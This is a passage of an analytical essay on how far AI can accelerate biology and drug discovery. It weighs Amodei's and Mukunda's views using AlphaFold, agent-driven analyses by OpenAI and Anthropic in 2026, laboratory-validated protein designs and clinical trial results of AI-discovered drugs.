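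A fixed speed-up has the same effect as a single increase in research effort. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the speed-up gives a one-time boost.

### Making the slow part shorter

The formula assumes that AI leaves everything except the thinking as it was. People who share Amodei's view reply that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments, replaces some with simulations, and speeds up others through automation. If all this makes the rest of the project *q* times as fast, then

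$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)/q + p/s}$$

A ten-year project might consist of three years of thinking and fourteen experiments of half a year each. If the thinking takes almost no time, the project still lasts seven years. If better choices also make half the experiments unnecessary, it lasts three and a half. If robots then halve the length of each remaining experiment, it lasts a year and nine months, 5.7 times as fast as originally. Cutting the experiments to a quarter of their original seven years raises *p*, the share of the project spent thinking, from 30% to 63% if the thinking is still counted as three years. A tenfold speed-up would require the experimental part to go seven times as fast.

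One of Mukunda's own stories supports this reply. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda tells the story to show that constant correction beats brilliance. But people invented the wind tunnel to get answers faster than they could by flying, and finding such substitutes takes intelligence.

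Amodei hopes for similar substitutes in medicine, such as cell cultures that replace experiments on live animals. He also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth of the patients. In January 2020 Moderna finished designing its covid vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Faster thinking could have saved almost none of those eleven months. The trial was quick because the vaccine worked very well and infections were common. In a trial for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, doctors would have to wait for the patients' condition to change even if the drug were excellent.

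Mukunda allows that intelligence might improve researchers' hit rate but says it can't avoid the time experiments take. This understates the value of a better hit rate. If one drug candidate in ten passes its trials and AI raises that to one in five, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs a year, although no single drug arrives sooner.

The current value of *p* varies even within biology. In *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, OpenAI cites researchers who argue that analysis now limits biology more than collecting samples does, because sequencing has become cheap. A scientist at the drug company Xaira told Buntz (2025), in *How Xaira aims to fuel biology’s ‘ImageNet moment’*, that his field was "data-bound or data-starved". He meant data from experiments that switch off genes to find out what each one causes, which are much rarer than genome sequences. OpenAI sells analysis and Xaira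 had just released a dataset, so each had a reason to stress its own bottleneck, but both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of data.

Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco company, connected Claude Sonnet 5 to a surgical robot and gave it 19 gene therapies to choose from for a live mouse with epilepsy. The model picked one, chose a brain region based on the literature and injected the therapy over about five minutes, according to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, a Hebrew report based on an article in Wired. A veterinary surgeon had opened the skull, and people had to approve the injection plan. The mouse survived, but the company doesn't yet know whether it has fewer seizures, and automating the injection didn't shorten the wait to find out.

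### AlphaFold, an earlier lift

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best case for studying what happens after AI removes a bottleneck in biology, because researchers have used it for several years. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, and by 2022 laboratories worldwide had collected roughly 200,000 in half a century. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

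The problem met Mukunda's conditions unusually well. AlphaFold learned from those 200,000 measured shapes, and a regular contest scored predictions against new measurements entrants hadn't seen. The gain also resembles the first year of a system working through a backlog. Once AlphaFold had predicted a shape for nearly every known protein, that task was largely finished, but harder questions remained about how proteins move and what binds to them.

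Experiments remained necessary after AlphaFold. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions of protein structures with experimental data and found that even confident predictions could be wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The laboratories that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, so AlphaFold's own effect could be smaller. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole increase, it was far smaller than the thousandfold increase in available structures.

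The evidence on drug discovery is mixed. In 2023 Masha Karelina, Joseph Noh and Ron Dror of Stanford used AlphaFold's shapes to predict how known drugs attach to their targets. Their predictions were much less accurate than those made with experimental shapes and no better than those made with older computer models. A year later, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that might bind to either of two receptors in the brain, once with AlphaFold's shapes and once with experimental ones. When they tested the best candidates in the laboratory, the hit rates were similar. AlphaFold's shapes can therefore help chemists find starting points for a drug, at least for some targets, but this is an early step in a process that usually takes more than a decade.

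### More papers on fewer topics

In a study published in Nature in 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined AI's effect across the natural sciences by identifying which of 41.3 million papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received more citations and became project leaders sooner. But as a group they studied a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and interaction between scientists was 22% lower, according to *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

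The suggested explanation, which fits Mukunda's premise, is that AI helps most in subjects with plentiful data and settled ways to judge results, so scientists who want to publish move there. This would make scientific progress look faster than it is, because the number of papers would rise as researchers left slower subjects for those where *p* is high.

A fall of 4.63% is small, as if a field that had covered 100 topics now covered about 95. Much of the threefold difference in papers may also come from who adopts AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt it first. Most of the papers that did use AI relied on earlier kinds of machine learning, so the study can't show how agents that read the literature will affect the choice of topics.

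### Leads from the agents of 2026

In biology, the agents have got as far as producing hypotheses, as two projects announced in the autumn of 2026 show. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, dated 21 October, presents the analysis of mouse-brain cells that Noah Smith cites as an example of research by a huge number of agents. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. The data came from PerturbAI, a company that had switched off 1,947 disease-related genes in the brains of 74 mice and measured gene activity in 7.7 million cells, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026).

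The analysis took 1,946 agents 32 minutes. Their leads include the gene DCTN1, which is associated with a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. Switching it off made cells more active in producing cholesterol. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* explains that the agents connected this with earlier research on faulty cholesterol transport. New experiments are needed to determine whether the faulty transport contributes to the disease.

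The researchers also tested whether many agents did better than one. Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. They preferred the report by many agents in 75% of their judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest a tie, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). On the largest task, the many agents together cited more than 700 publications, and the single agent cited 11. *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, another article by the same Chinese technology site, points out that experts' preferences don't measure whether the conclusions are right.

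It adds that nobody timed human scientists on the same work. The estimate of months to a year also assumes that people would take the genes one at a time, so a team of twelve who divided them up might need a month. Even so, 32 minutes is much faster. The effect on the whole project is smaller, because PerturbAI needed months to produce the data. If the experiment took six months and people would have needed six more for the analysis, the agents cut the total from twelve months to six. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that the paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, doesn't show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

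The other announcement came from Anthropic on 23 September and concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of them for 21 hours, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR has a similar pattern, and Amodei wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

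Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, calling the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's scientists don't yet know what the discovery does. The company says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such a search.

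Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. They hadn't published the pattern, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV found no established evidence that the company had used the Copenhagen work.

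Outsiders can't tell whether Mestre's fear is justified without access to Anthropic's training data. If it is, the case provides little evidence about Claude's ability to make discoveries. If it isn't, Claude found in a day something that specialists also considered worth years of study, which would be good evidence that it can recognise a promising lead. In either case, finding out what the system does requires the same slow experiments.

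### Results confirmed in the laboratory

Other results have passed a laboratory test, although the main reports come from OpenAI itself. *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes the company's work with Retro Biosciences on the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. A small OpenAI model, trained mostly on protein sequences, designed new versions of these proteins. In cell cultures, the new versions raised signs of this change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. The researchers repeated the result with cells from several donors and different ways of delivering the proteins.

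*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (OpenAI, December 2025) reports that GPT-5 raised the efficiency of a method for copying DNA in bacteria 79-fold. The bacteria still need time to grow, so the work doesn't go 79 times as fast. Such a gain shortens a project only where low yields had forced scientists to repeat the step.

A later test is closer to drug design. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. GPT-6.2 is a general model, and specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. Predicting a complete protein structure, AlphaFold's speciality, remained a clear weakness.

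These experiments show that AI can propose changes that work in real cells and test tubes, which the analyses of existing data can't show. They also support the claim that better choices make experiments more productive. But none of the three measured how much sooner a research project reached its goal. A protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

### Treatments

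A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small number of people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. As of April 2026, only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached human trials, and none fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

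In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported phase 3 success for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that earlier developers had found with the help of computer simulations of how molecules bind. Some people count it as an AI drug, while others consider it ordinary chemistry done with good software.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a clearer case, because AI helped to choose the biological target as well as design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. These results are encouraging, but the groups were too small and the trial too short to show that the drug works. Insilico took about 18 months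 to get from the target to a candidate drug, then spent most of the next four years testing it. If AI had completed that first stage instantly, the company would have saved about a quarter of the total time.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how AI-discovered molecules had performed in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 had succeeded, a higher rate than the industry average. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four had succeeded, which is about average. This suggests that AI had become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, but not at choosing ones that treat disease effectively. With only ten molecules, however, the true success rate in phase 2 could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

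Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called technology leaders' timelines for AI drug development "complete BS". According to NDTV Profit, he said that no working drug had come independently from about 50 AI companies and 10,000 compounds. Demis Hassabis has predicted that AI could compress a decade of drug development into weeks. AI might design a molecule that quickly, but nobody can find out in weeks whether a drug is still safe after a year of use.

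The trial results provide almost no evidence about the newest systems, because the molecules now in phase 2 or 3 come from software that is several years old. Drug development usually takes 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a molecule designed with GPT-6.2 in late 2026 would reach patients between 2036 and 2038, around or after the date by which Amodei expects cancer and Alzheimer's to be relics of the past. For his forecast to come true, AI would have to shorten testing, or the cures would have to come largely from drugs already in development.
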